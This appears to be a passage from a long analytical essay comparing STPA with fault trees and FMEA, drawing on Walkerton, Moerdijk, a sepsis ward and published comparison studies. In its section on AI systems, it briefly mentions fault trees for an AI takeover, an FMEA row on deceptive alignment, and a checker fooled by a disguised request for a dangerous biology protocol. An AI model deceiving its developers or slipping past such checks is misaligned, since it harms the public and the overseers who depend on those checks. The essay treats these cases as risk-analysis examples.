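According to Leveson and colleagues, the accident involved no physical failures. But the people who ran the water utility had broken rules. For more than 20 years, its staff had skipped the chlorine measurement on most days and written made-up figures in the log. The foreman, Frank Koebel, skipped it again while bacteria were entering Well 5. O'Connor concluded that a measurement would almost certainly have shown that no chlorine was left. On 17 May, a laboratory told Frank's brother Stan, the general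 manager, that it had found *E. coli* in the town's water. Two days later, Stan told health officials that the water was "okay".

Government representatives argued at the inquiry that Stan Koebel or the utility was solely to blame. An investigator looking for a failed part could stop there and blame the brothers. Leveson and colleagues instead examined what each controller above them did, what it believed and what information it wasn't receiving. The table summarizes their account and adds some details from the inquiry.

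| Controller | What it did or left undone | What it believed | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial government | Ended public water testing for towns without requiring private laboratories to report bad results to officials | The risks were manageable | Any check on the effects of the change |
| Ministry of the Environment | Set no operating conditions for Well 5 and did not follow up a critical inspection in 1998 | Utilities were following its guidelines | Honest records from the utility |
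| Local health unit | Told people to boil their water only on 21 May | The utility was running the water system properly | The laboratory's results of 17 May |
| The utility's elected commissioners | Left operations to the general manager | The manager would correct the problems | Any check on whether he had |
| The operators | Used too little chlorine | Untreated well water was safe to drink | The measurements they skipped |

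The health unit received no reports of bad test results and assumed that the water was safe, much as the clinician who hears no alert assumes that the infant is well. That assumption had been reasonable until 1996, because government laboratories tested the town's water and shared bad results with the authorities as well as the utility. Then the province closed that service to save money, and towns had to hire private laboratories. A guideline asked laboratories to notify officials, but no law required it. The health minister asked for such a law in 1997, and the environment minister declined. The laboratory that Walkerton hired in May 2000 didn't know about the guideline and considered its results confidential, so it told only Stan Koebel.

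A control loop can fail when a controller fails to make proper use of the feedback it has, as well as when feedback is missing, and the ministry's loop failed in both ways. Between January and April 2000, the town's previous laboratory notified the ministry five times of bacteria that suggested surface water was getting into the supply. Each time, the ministry phoned the utility, accepted its assurances and did not tell the local health officer, though the law required it to. Its inspectors could also have found the false chlorine figures in the utility's logs, but nobody had told them to check the logs carefully.

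Leveson and colleagues drew Ontario's control structure twice, once as the province had planned it and once as it stood in May 2000. Many of the feedback channels in the first diagram had disappeared or stopped working by the time of the accident. Farming had also changed. The county's cattle and hogs now produced as much waste as 1.6 million people, and nobody had checked whether the old safeguards were still adequate. Leveson and colleagues call this asynchronous evolution, meaning that one part of a system changes without corresponding changes in the parts that depend on it.

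The STAMP account does not estimate how much difference each flaw made, as O'Connor tried to do. Continuous monitors at Well 5 would have prevented the outbreak. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's chapter on the budget cuts, a law requiring laboratories to notify officials would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses but probably no deaths. The same chapter reports no direct evidence that the cuts caused the ministry to skip the follow-up inspection, although they made an inspection less likely. By 1999–2000, the local office could spend fewer than eight hours a year on each of its 54 municipal water systems. The control structure shows all these flaws side by side, so a government that could afford to fix only one would learn more from O'Connor's estimates.

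### The problem of hindsight

Leveson and colleagues took most of their facts about Walkerton from O'Connor's report, which had already identified causes at every level from the operators to the cabinet. O'Connor did this without STAMP, after hearing 114 witnesses. The case shows that the theory can organise what investigators have learned, but not that an analyst using it in 1996 would have predicted the outbreak.

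The handbook's brake example has a similar weakness. Leveson and Thomas list a wet runway and a crosswind among the reasons Autobrake might fail to detect a touchdown, but both conditions were present in the Warsaw accident, 25 years before the handbook appeared.

However, at least one of the flaws at Walkerton was foreseeable. In January 2000, staff at the environment ministry warned the government that nothing now ensured that officials would hear about bad test results. An STPA of the 1996 reform would probably have raised the same problem, since STPA analysts look for missing feedback. But the government ignored its own staff, and it could have ignored an STPA report just as easily.

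Leveson's current case for the method, published in April 2026, also relies on a past accident. In 2014, operators at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst. They warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded even though the protective devices had all worked as designed.

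Leveson distinguishes three levels of causes: the events, the conditions that produced them, and the systemic reasons why those conditions existed. At Moerdijk, everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and no one had repeated the tests. Higher up, Dutch regulators with limited resources mostly checked that Shell had the right documents. Leveson argues that the process industry has concentrated on the events and their immediate conditions, and that correcting the systemic causes would prevent more accidents.

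This explanation is convincing, but it doesn't answer the objection about hindsight. STPA would have required a team working before the explosion to look for wrong process models, but someone on the team would still have had to doubt a chemical assumption that the whole plant accepted. Leveson notes that the new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, so evidence against the assumption already existed.

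Leveson's better reply is Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team examined its carbon dioxide removal system with HAZOP, which looks for deviations from intended operation, and proposed 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later showed that the team had missed a flaw in the design, which did not ensure that a gas supply valve would close when another unit shut down. A separate STPA team then analysed the same system, using only information from before the plant opened and knowing nothing about the fire. They identified the fire's causes and the necessary corrections.

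This is good evidence that STPA can find such a flaw in advance, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than HAZOP, because HAZOP had already missed this incident. HAZOP produced 436 recommendations, but Leveson doesn't say how many the STPA team made, so it is hard to tell how many other warnings a manager would have had to read to find the one that mattered.

### Parties missing from the diagram

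Analysts can find a dangerous interaction only if they have included the parties to it in their diagram. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that the components included "will obviously influence the causal factors considered". A diagram of only Walkerton's wells and operators would have led analysts back to the Koebel brothers. An analyst in the early 1990s might well have included the ministries but would have had no reason to include a private laboratory.

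The handbook advises starting with a simple diagram of the whole system. This should help analysts identify parties that the diagram already includes within a larger box, but it helps less with a party that nobody has thought of.

To deal with changes that come after the analysis, Leveson proposes that analysts write down the assumptions safety depends on and that companies watch for signs that these no longer hold. At Moerdijk, a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have done this. The proposal seems sensible, though people rarely write down assumptions they don't realise they are making.

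### Influence without authority

The vocabulary of control and feedback also describes some relationships poorly. Residents of Walkerton disliked the taste of chlorine and pressed the utility to use less. They had no authority over the operators, but they may have affected the water more than the ministry's guidelines did. Two nurses who compare their impressions of a sick infant don't control each other either. An analyst can draw their conversation as feedback, but the diagram would show little about whether a junior nurse feels able to disagree with a senior one.

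Leveson and colleagues recorded the residents' complaints and the hostility to regulation that discouraged officials from proposing new laws, but they listed both as "context" for the controllers' decisions. This keeps the information, but no step requires an analyst who works through the control actions one by one to ask about it.

In *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues more broadly that complex systems with many distributed parts expose a fundamental limitation of STPA, and proposes an extension. Other safety researchers prefer methods such as FRAM, which maps how activities depend on one another and doesn't require a hierarchy of controllers.

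Leveson and Thomas could reply that they count culture and self-interest as controls. That lets analysts include informal influence in the diagram, but it makes "control" mean little more than "influence". They could also point to step 4, where analysts ask why a person made a poor decision. Pressure from residents would be a good explanation of why an operator used too little chlorine. In the Veterans Affairs analysis, clinicians' loss of trust in the alerts was a similar influence, but the analysts had interviewed staff and could hardly have learned about it from an organisation chart.

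For Walkerton, Leveson and colleagues added a second kind of model, called system dynamics, in which arrows show how one quantity raises or lowers another over time. In their model, annoyance with red tape reduces government oversight, less oversight weakens the reporting of test results, and weaker reporting delays the response to contamination. The arrows don't have to represent commands, so the model can show slow, informal pressure that a control structure tends to miss. However, building such a model is not one of the four steps of STPA.

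## How do fault trees and FMEA differ from STPA?

Fault tree analysts work down from one unwanted event, and FMEA analysts work up from individual failures. STPA analysts instead start from who controls what. The two older methods can also produce probabilities and rankings, but the four steps of STPA do not.

### A fault tree for the sepsis ward

A fault tree starts with the unwanted event, which engineers call the top event. Below it, the analyst writes the events that could cause it and joins them with gates. Under an AND gate, all the events must happen to cause the event above, and under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way until they reach basic events, which they decide not to break down further.

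This small tree covers one infant who is developing sepsis. The probabilities are invented, and the tree assumes for now that a clinician who receives an alert always orders the test.

- **Top event:** nobody orders a blood test within X hours of sepsis beginning (AND gate)
  - The early-warning system sends no alert (OR gate)
    - A: No measurements reach the system (0.01)
    - B: The server is down (0.01)
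    - C: The model's score stays below the alert threshold (0.10)
  - D: Staff miss the signs on their ordinary checks (0.20)

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event and includes no unneeded events. The minimal cut sets in this tree are A with D, B with D, and C with D. Since D belongs to all of them, better ordinary checks would help no matter what went wrong with the alert. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, reproduces an early Bell Laboratories tree for a bursting hot water tank in which a stuck relief valve likewise belongs to every minimal cut set. Most analysts use cut sets to predict what can go wrong, but Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, adapt them to explain a failure that has already happened.

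The arithmetic takes two lines:

- Chance of no alert: 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.118
- Chance of the top event: 0.118 × 0.20 = 0.024

So the ward would miss about 2.4% of cases, compared with 20% if it relied on ordinary checks alone. The hospital can also use the tree to decide where to spend money. Halving the number of lost measurements would only reduce the miss rate to 2.3%, whereas halving the number of signs that staff miss would reduce it to 1.2%.

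Both lines assume that the basic events are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't make another more or less likely. That is doubtful on this ward, because in the STPA's first loss scenario the clinician took the lack of an alert as a sign that the infant was well. If staff who hear no alert miss 60% of cases instead of 20%, the chance of the top event is 0.118 × 0.60, or 7.1%, about three times the first answer.

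Engineers have made this mistake when far more was at stake. Thomas recalls that each booster joint on the space shuttle Challenger had a primary and a backup O-ring, a type of seal. Engineers originally believed the two were independent, but cold weather and mechanical pressure affected both, and they failed together in 1986.

A calculated probability can also be wrong because of an ordinary mistake. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, works through a fault tree for two pumps that can each fail in four ways, which gives 16 minimal cut sets. If each basic event has a probability of 0.01, as the review states, the top event has a probability of about 0.0016. The review gives 0.148, which is nearly a hundred times higher.

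### An FMEA of the same ward

FMEA analysts list what each part or step is supposed to do and then how it could fail. Rismani and colleagues used the car industry's scoring scales in their text-to-image study. The analyst gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe its effect is, how often its cause is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number (RPN), and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

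Three rows for the early-warning system might look like this, again with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measurements reach the system | No alert, late treatment | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 |
| The model scores a sick infant too low | No alert, late treatment | 9 | 10 | 9 | 810 |
| The system sends an alert for a healthy infant | Needless blood test | 3 | 10 | 9 | 270 |

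For the first row, the calculation is 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. The lost measurements get a fairly low detection score because a nurse would probably notice the problem during a routine equipment check.

The ranking puts the model's misses first, which seems right, but it puts a needless blood test above lost measurements, a fault that could kill an infant. If the team had scored that fault 5 for detection instead of 4, its RPN would be 315 and the order would reverse.

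The scores are ordinal. They rank failures, but the gaps between scores have no fixed size, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. The occurrence scores above roughly follow a scale in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which runs from failure rates below 0.01% to rates above 5%. Failures in the top band are at least 500 times as frequent as those in the bottom band, but their score is only ten times as high. The scale also stops too low for machine learning, since a model that misses 10% of cases and one that misses 40% would both score 10.

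*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, the published version of that work, scores a clinical AI system using FMEA. A model that isn't robust has the worst detection score of any cause listed and a risk priority number (RPN, occurrence × severity × detection) of 240 (3 × 8 × 10). Two causes of a clinician misreading the data tie at 120: ordinary human error (3 × 10 × 4) and faulty AI output (6 × 10 × 2), which occurs more often but is easier to notice. A hospital would need different remedies for these two causes, which can't be seen from the RPN alone. It is safer to look at severity first and treat the RPN as a rough guide.

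### The results beside the STPA row

The STPA row for the blood test had four unsafe control actions: not ordering the test for a sick infant, ordering it for an anaemic infant with no sign of infection, ordering it too late, and ordering it after the first dose of antibiotics.

The fault tree covers the missing and late orders. The needless test would need a second tree, because each tree has only one top event. Thomas points out that fault tree analysts need some other method to choose their top events. They could use the hazards from the first step of STPA.

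An FMEA analyst could find the antibiotics problem by going through the ward's procedure step by step. "The sample shows no bacteria" is an obvious failure mode for a blood test, and a doctor on the team would know that antibiotics can cause it. An STPA analyst finds the same problem by asking what happens if the order comes out of sequence, and needs the same medical knowledge to answer.

FMEA is weaker on the second loss scenario, in which a clinician dismisses a correct alert after a week of false ones. The false alarms and the dismissed alert would be in separate rows of the FMEA table, and each false alarm does little harm by itself. Analysts consider one failure at a time, so they may never record that the false alarms caused the dismissal.

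| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One unwanted event | Each part or step | Each control action |
| What the analyst finds easily | Combinations, such as a missing alert and a missed sign | Single faults, such as a dead server or a wrong data format | Orders that come late or out of sequence, and the beliefs behind them |
| What the analyst easily misses | Any cause that nobody thinks to add | Harm that builds up across several rows | How often anything happens, and small hardware faults if the diagram is coarse |
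| What the analyst must know first | The top event, the design, and failure probabilities for any calculation | The parts or steps, how they tend to fail, and an agreed scoring scale | The losses, the controllers, and what each can do and find out |
| Result | Minimal cut sets and a probability | A ranked list of failure modes | Unranked unsafe control actions, scenarios and requirements |

Teikari considers the lack of guidance a clear weakness of fault trees and FMEA. Engineers alone decide which top events to study and which failure modes to list, so the results are highly subjective. HAZOP gives more guidance. The team pairs guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow or pressure, then works out what each deviation would do.

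### Can a fault tree include people and interactions?

The fault trees that Thomas reproduces don't quite support the idea that fault trees can only include component failures. Advocates of STPA sometimes write as if this were true. Thomas, for example, says that such methods leave out whole classes of causes "by definition".

One fault tree, for an aircraft collision avoidance system, includes an air traffic controller who believes an alert is false and another who sees the conflict but has no time to resolve it. These are human errors, and the first is almost the same as the clinician dismissing an alert. Thomas's more specific criticism is that the tree leaves out a controller who doesn't notice the alert on the screen. A second tree, for new airspace procedures, includes controllers who check the difference in aircraft speeds incorrectly but leaves out controllers who don't check it at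 all.

So a fault tree can include human error if analysts think of it. The sepsis tree needs only one more box under the OR gate, for a clinician who dismisses a correct alert. If clinicians dismiss 15% of correct alerts, the chance that no alert leads to a test rises from 11.8% to 25%, and the probability of the top event rises from 2.4% to 5%. Leaving out the box would therefore understate the risk by more than half.

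The same is true of many interactions. Teikari's list of standard symbols includes one for events that are not failures, such as a system changing its operating mode. An engineer could therefore draw the aircraft brake problem as a tree, with the anti-skid function easing the brakes and the wheel speed signal dropping to zero under an AND gate. But nothing in the procedure would have led the engineer to combine those two events. STPA analysts find the combination by asking what could mislead the brakes' controller.

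Thomas has a stronger case on two other points. The first is that putting a human error in a box doesn't explain it. "Controller believes alert is false" is of little use to a designer until someone finds out why, and fault tree analysts often stop there because they have no rule for where to stop. A careful analyst could add another layer for the week of false alarms, but many don't.

The second is that a tree has no good way to show a loop. On the ward, false alarms make clinicians ignore alerts. Developers might then raise the threshold, which causes more missed cases, and lower it again after an infant dies. Each event is both a cause and an effect of the others. A tree can show one pass around this loop, but not how the loop develops over months.

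### What the older methods do better

Fault trees work well when there are records of how often components fail. A manufacturer that has sold thousands of pumps knows roughly how many fail each year, and an engineer can use that figure to decide whether a plant needs a second pump or a third. STPA offers no way to make that decision.

Fault trees and FMEA are also easier to take up than STPA. Teikari rates the expertise a team needs in the method as medium for FMEA and HAZOP, medium to high for fault trees, and high for STPA. In a HAZOP, only the team's leader needs to know the method well. However, Teikari estimates that FMEA takes at least four people, while one person can do a fault tree or an STPA. A method that is easier to take up also isn't necessarily faster to use. In the text-to-image study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis with either method.

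Certifiers also know the older methods. In 1970 the US aviation regulator adopted criteria for the probability of failures in aircraft systems, and fault trees then became common in civil aviation. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, lists fault trees and FMEA as suitable techniques. Finland's nuclear regulator doesn't name a method in its guide, but it tells plant designers to examine every component whose failure could affect a safety function, one failure at a time, which is close to a description of FMEA. A company that submitted only an STPA might still have had to do the older kind of analysis, even if the STPA had satisfied the company itself. STPA has gained its own SAE standard since Teikari wrote in 2014, but the older methods were established several decades earlier.

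### Is it a defect that STPA gives no probabilities?

Many of the risks that an STPA identifies have no failure records. Thomas argues that analysts shouldn't try to quantify them, because a requirement is either flawed or sound. If engineers know that it is flawed, they should fix it. If they estimate a 30% chance that it is flawed, they don't know whether it is, and their time would be better spent finding out.

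Thomas makes a similar argument about people. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, operators bypassed the proper venting system and released hydrocarbons into the open air. A fault tree analyst would have treated this as a random event and given it a probability. But supervisors encouraged the shortcut because it saved time, and it had worked before. Anyone who knew this could have predicted and prevented it. Attempts to measure human error for fault trees also have a poor record. Boeing tried it with pilots in simulators in the 1960s and found the work slow and people too complex to assess accurately.

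*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues, by contrast, that scenarios without numerical estimates can't support decisions about trade-offs. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Numbers let a company compare risks, see which step in a scenario most needs a safeguard, and state how uncertain it is. Where data are lacking, the paper suggests asking trained experts for estimates, expressing these as ranges, and revising them as evidence comes in.

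They also warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise, and that an estimate is only as good as its assumptions. Thomas is harsher about expert estimates, which are usually overconfident and vary a lot between experts. Methods for reducing bias may make experts agree more without making their estimates more accurate.

Thomas's argument is convincing for a flaw that engineers can find and remove. It is less convincing as advice to a manager who can't investigate everything. Crombie and Byrne's STPA led to over 100 proposed remedies, and someone had to decide which to pay for first. A rough estimate that one flaw is ten times as likely as another would help with that decision, even though each flaw either exists or doesn't.

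The argument also fits machine learning badly. Thomas was writing in 2012 about software that people wrote line by line. Teikari similarly says that analysts have to skip the probability steps for software, because a program is either correct or incorrect and developers would fix a known error. The developers of the sepsis model know that it will miss some infants and can't fix those errors one at a time, but they can count the misses on past patients. That gives them a failure rate, although it may change when the model moves to a hospital with different patients or equipment. STPA has no step that uses this rate, which is a defect when the system is a statistical model.

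Neither STPA nor fault trees and FMEA offer much help with a catastrophe that has never happened. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques that companies building highly capable AI could borrow from other industries. They prioritize methods that don't need numbers, because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is so hard to estimate. They still think companies should at least try to estimate it, because numbers make concerns concrete and easier to compare.

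The two kinds of analysis are compatible. Touzet and colleagues stress that an analyst needs a scenario before they can sensibly estimate a probability. On the sepsis ward, the most important correction to the fault tree, from 2.4% to 7.1%, came from an STPA loss scenario about a clinician's false belief. An analyst could use STPA to find scenarios and a fault tree to calculate probabilities for those that have data. Teikari found very little reported experience of combining them.

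### Fault trees and FMEA on AI systems

FMEA has been more popular than fault trees for AI, probably because developers build a model in steps that an analyst can list. In the text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA to the six filtering steps that turn raw data into a training set and found 22 failure modes, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words used by particular social groups. The finished model would then misinterpret prompts from artists in those groups.

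This result counts against the claim in the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) that FMEA cannot detect complex system-level ethical failures. An FMEA analyst can trace the effects of one filter's mistake well beyond the filter itself. But the STPA in the same study also identified a problem between teams, in which the responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late.

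In *FMEA-AI*, Li and Chignell (2022) kept FMEA's steps but changed the scoring. The analyst names the groups of users that each failure affects and considers fairness, defined as satisfying people's claims in proportion, when scoring likelihood and severity. An ordinary impact assessment gives one risk level for a whole AI system, whereas their method gives one for each failure mode, so a company can see which component is unfair to which group. They chose FMEA partly because engineers already know it and would resist it less than something new. The scores are still ordinal, so multiplying them would raise the same problem as before.

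Newer versions of FMEA cover more of the organisation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that includes unclear escalation paths, excessive trust in automation, and communication failures between AI agents, along with the signals that would reveal each problem. STPA's advocates regard much of this as STPA's domain. The analyst still has to think of each failure mode, but a published list makes that easier.

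Researchers have used fault trees mainly for much larger risks. In 2017, Barrett and Baum drew fault trees for a scenario in which a highly capable AI takes over. Koessler and Schuett left fault trees off their list of recommended techniques. They thought yes-or-no events and straight causal chains were too simple for risks that involve technology, markets and politics at once, although variations might be useful. They also excluded many methods designed for hardware reliability because they expected hardware failures to matter less. They did recommend STPA and the bow tie, a diagram that joins a fault tree of causes to a tree of consequences around one central event and marks the safeguards on both sides.

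Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree whose top event is an AI disinformation campaign that "successfully destabilizes a democratic election". Below it are events such as convincing fake videos and a failure of human oversight to detect them. Unlike a pump's failure to deliver enough water, destabilisation is a matter of degree, and two analysts might disagree about whether the top event had happened.

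They also give a sample FMEA row for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals but doesn't. They rate its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as low but not zero, and its chance of detection as extremely low, and conclude that it deserves heavy investment. That may well be right, but no failure records support the occurrence rating. Their STPA example concerns a company's process for controlling a model's responses to users. An automated checker approves a disguised request for a dangerous biology protocol, and the human who could override it acts too late. This example doesn't provide a probability either, but it shows the company which decision went wrong and who needed to act sooner.

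## Does STPA find more than the older methods on the same system?

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. A longer list of findings supports "many more", but one serious hazard that an FMEA catches and an STPA misses counts against "every". Studies by outsiders mostly support the claim that STPA finds more, but their results conflict on whether it finds everything the older methods do.

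### A controlled experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA at the University of Stuttgart. They knew of no earlier controlled experiment on the three methods. They randomly assigned 21 students, 16 of them master's students in information technology, to three groups of seven. All the students had some background in embedded software but rated their experience of safety analysis as low.

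Each group analysed the software of a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and the aircraft collision warning device TCAS. The groups changed method for each system:

| System | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| TCAS | Group A | Group C | Group B |

This arrangement makes it less likely that one strong group or one easy system will make a method look better than it is. For each task, the students had two hours of training in the method, then two hours to analyse the system and agree on a list of software safety requirements. They did not know the researchers' hypotheses.

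For each system, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner worked out what share of all the reported requirements came from each method. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as missing inputs and wrong outputs, and worked out how many of the types each method covered. These are the averages over the three systems:

| Measure | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
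| Share of requirement types | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The STPA groups reported about a third more requirements than the FMEA groups and almost twice as many as the fault tree groups. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for FMEA and p = 0.001 for fault trees).

STPA also took significantly longer: 22 minutes more than FMEA (p = 0.006) and 28 minutes more than fault trees (p = 0.002). Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it less efficient for this reason, but they measure efficiency by time alone. Per minute of work, the STPA groups still produced about 10% more requirements than the FMEA groups. The STPA sessions averaged 116 of the 120 minutes available, so the groups may have run out of time.

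In a questionnaire, the students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The difference closest to statistical significance was in ease of use between FMEA and STPA (p = 0.064). They rated STPA more applicable to the task than FMEA (p = 0.003), although the paper's abstract reports no difference in applicability.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not represent professionals and that 21 is a small sample. The effective sample was even smaller, because the students worked in groups and produced only nine lists of requirements, three for each method. The researchers also counted requirements without judging their importance, so a trivial one added as much to a method's score as a vital one. Their list of types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

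The experiment is little help in judging whether STPA finds everything that the other methods find. The three shares of requirements add up to exactly 100%, which can only happen if a requirement on two lists counted twice or if the lists had nothing in common, so the shares don't show how much the lists overlapped. The figures for types are more informative. On average, an STPA group missed 30% of the types that the methods produced between them. Some of those types may not have applied to the system being analyzed, but STPA doesn't seem to find everything, at least when beginners use it.

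### FMEA and STPA on a car's collision avoidance system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) tested the overlap more directly in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They noted that STPA's developers had taken part in the earlier comparisons with methods like FMEA, and wanted to check the results. The system they analyzed warns a driver about a possible collision and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't respond.

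Sulaman had published an STPA of this system in 2014. Beer, a consultant with long experience of software testing, then did an FMEA using the same documents but without seeing the STPA results. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. "Hazard" has a looser meaning here than in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, and includes problems such as a missing signal or a faulty calculation. When the team matched the two lists, 13 of the FMEA's hazards had a counterpart in the STPA and 8 did not. The number of hazards that only STPA found is 9 in the text but 11 in the matching table, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two in the FMEA.

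One of the eight hazards that STPA missed was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which could cause a crash. No hazard in the FMEA had a higher risk priority number. Another missed hazard was an attacker imitating a sensor. The FMEA did not include any of the three STPA hazards in which the car brakes without need. STPA analysts are likely to find that kind of hazard because they have to ask what happens if a controller gives a command at the wrong moment.

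Sulaman and colleagues found no clear difference between the types of hazard that STPA and FMEA identified. Both methods found many software problems, contrary to claims that FMEA cannot find them. Neither found any human errors, and the researchers attributed this to the driver's small role in the system. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing communication, while FMEA gave a ranking. The researchers concluded that the methods complement each other, since neither had found all the hazards.

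An advocate of STPA could blame the missed braking hazard on the analysis rather than the method. Switching to manual braking is a control action, and an analyst who had put it in the diagram would have had to ask what happens if it doesn't occur. This is probably right, but it changes the claim from "STPA finds everything" to "a sufficiently good analyst would find everything with STPA". An advocate of FMEA could say much the same about the false braking, since "brakes without need" is an obvious way for a brake to fail. A company choosing a method needs to know what its own analysts are likely to find with it.

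### A nuclear shutdown system

A study of the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario gives the developers better support. The station's owner, Ontario Power Generation, had already analysed the computers that shut down the reactors and wanted to know whether newer methods would improve on the results. In a master's thesis at McMaster University, *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, Song (2012) applied STPA to one shutdown function, in which a computer sends a signal to shut down the reactor when neutron power rises too high.

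Song entered the STPA results in an FMEA worksheet and compared them with the plant's original FMEA. STPA identified essentially all the hazards, failure modes and causes in the original, plus others involving the computer, the operator and the connections between components. Song was trying to improve on the existing FMEA, so the new analysis was probably not blind to it, which makes the overlap less impressive.

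Song wrote that the additional items "were not significant" and did not affect the conclusions of the original report. Several of Ontario Power Generation's other safety analyses of the plant had already dealt with the extra information. Song still recommended STPA, partly because FMEA gives analysts little guidance on how to look for failures.

STPA's extra findings mattered more for a US missile defence system described in *Application of STPA to Subsea Systems* (Kim and Lundteigen, 2018). The system had already gone through standard hazard analyses, but an STPA then found so many flaws that deployment was delayed six months while engineers fixed them. How much STPA adds may therefore depend less on FMEA or fault trees themselves than on how thoroughly people have already examined the system.

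### The developers' own comparisons

The claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find comes largely from studies in which its developers took part. In *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues (2014) examined a Japanese cargo spacecraft that supplies the International Space Station and was certified with the help of fault trees. They report that STPA found every hazardous scenario in the fault tree analysis, along with additional causal factors. According to Sulaman and colleagues' summary, the additions included problems with software, system design and the integration of the spacecraft's parts.

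The spacecraft team included people from the Japanese space agency as well as Leveson and Thomas, and it did the STPA after the fault trees were complete. It is unclear from the abstract whether the analysts had seen the fault trees beforehand. This matters a lot for a claim of complete overlap, because analysts who had read the earlier results would almost inevitably include them, and might otherwise have missed some.

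Another study from Leveson's group applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, where radar coverage is poor. The analysis produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official documents. This result is clear and checkable, but it counts only what STPA added.

The usual guide to safety assessment in civil aviation, ARP 4761, combines fault trees, FMEA and several other techniques, and includes a worked example on an aircraft's wheel brakes. Leveson and colleagues (2014) applied STPA to the same brakes in *A Comparison of STPA and the ARP 4761 Safety Assessment Process*. They concluded that STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) made the same argument at a safety conference in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment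 Processes*.

The analysts must have known the earlier results, because the standard prints them. On a safety engineers' mailing list, Matthew Squair pointed out that the comparison was only with the standard's worked example. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Ladkin (2014) replied that redoing a worked example is a normal way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising too far from it. He also agreed with Leveson's team that engineers have to do better than the traditional methods. A worked example is meant to teach a procedure and may leave out much that a full assessment of a real aircraft would include, so some of the omissions may come from the example and not from ARP 4761.

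Researchers outside Leveson's group have also preferred STPA to functional hazard analysis, a technique in ARP 4761 that examines how each of a system's functions could fail. Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, compared the two methods' processes, how well each dealt with interactions between systems, and the quality of the requirements. They concluded that STPA was the better choice for systems with a lot of interacting software, though they also drew lessons for improving both methods.

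### The aviation regulators' evaluation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a larger evaluation, in which about 20 experts from the FAA, NASA, ICAO and the European and Brazilian aviation regulators learned STPA and tried it on real systems. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes the results. The FAA reissued the report in May 2025 only to add an agency code.

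Professional teams had already assessed these systems with the standard methods. The participants compared their findings with those assessments, and then with safety problems that had emerged in operation. Neither group had known about these problems when it did its analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that the professionals had overlooked.

This was a sensible design, but the report gives no figures for how many flaws the participants found, how many they missed, or how many of their warnings turned out to be unimportant. The published results are mostly survey answers. On every question, more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed, and all of them said that STPA adds something to current practice. Most believed that it would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than existing methods. They answered several years after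 two crashes had made those problems famous, so their belief is weak evidence of what they would have found in advance.

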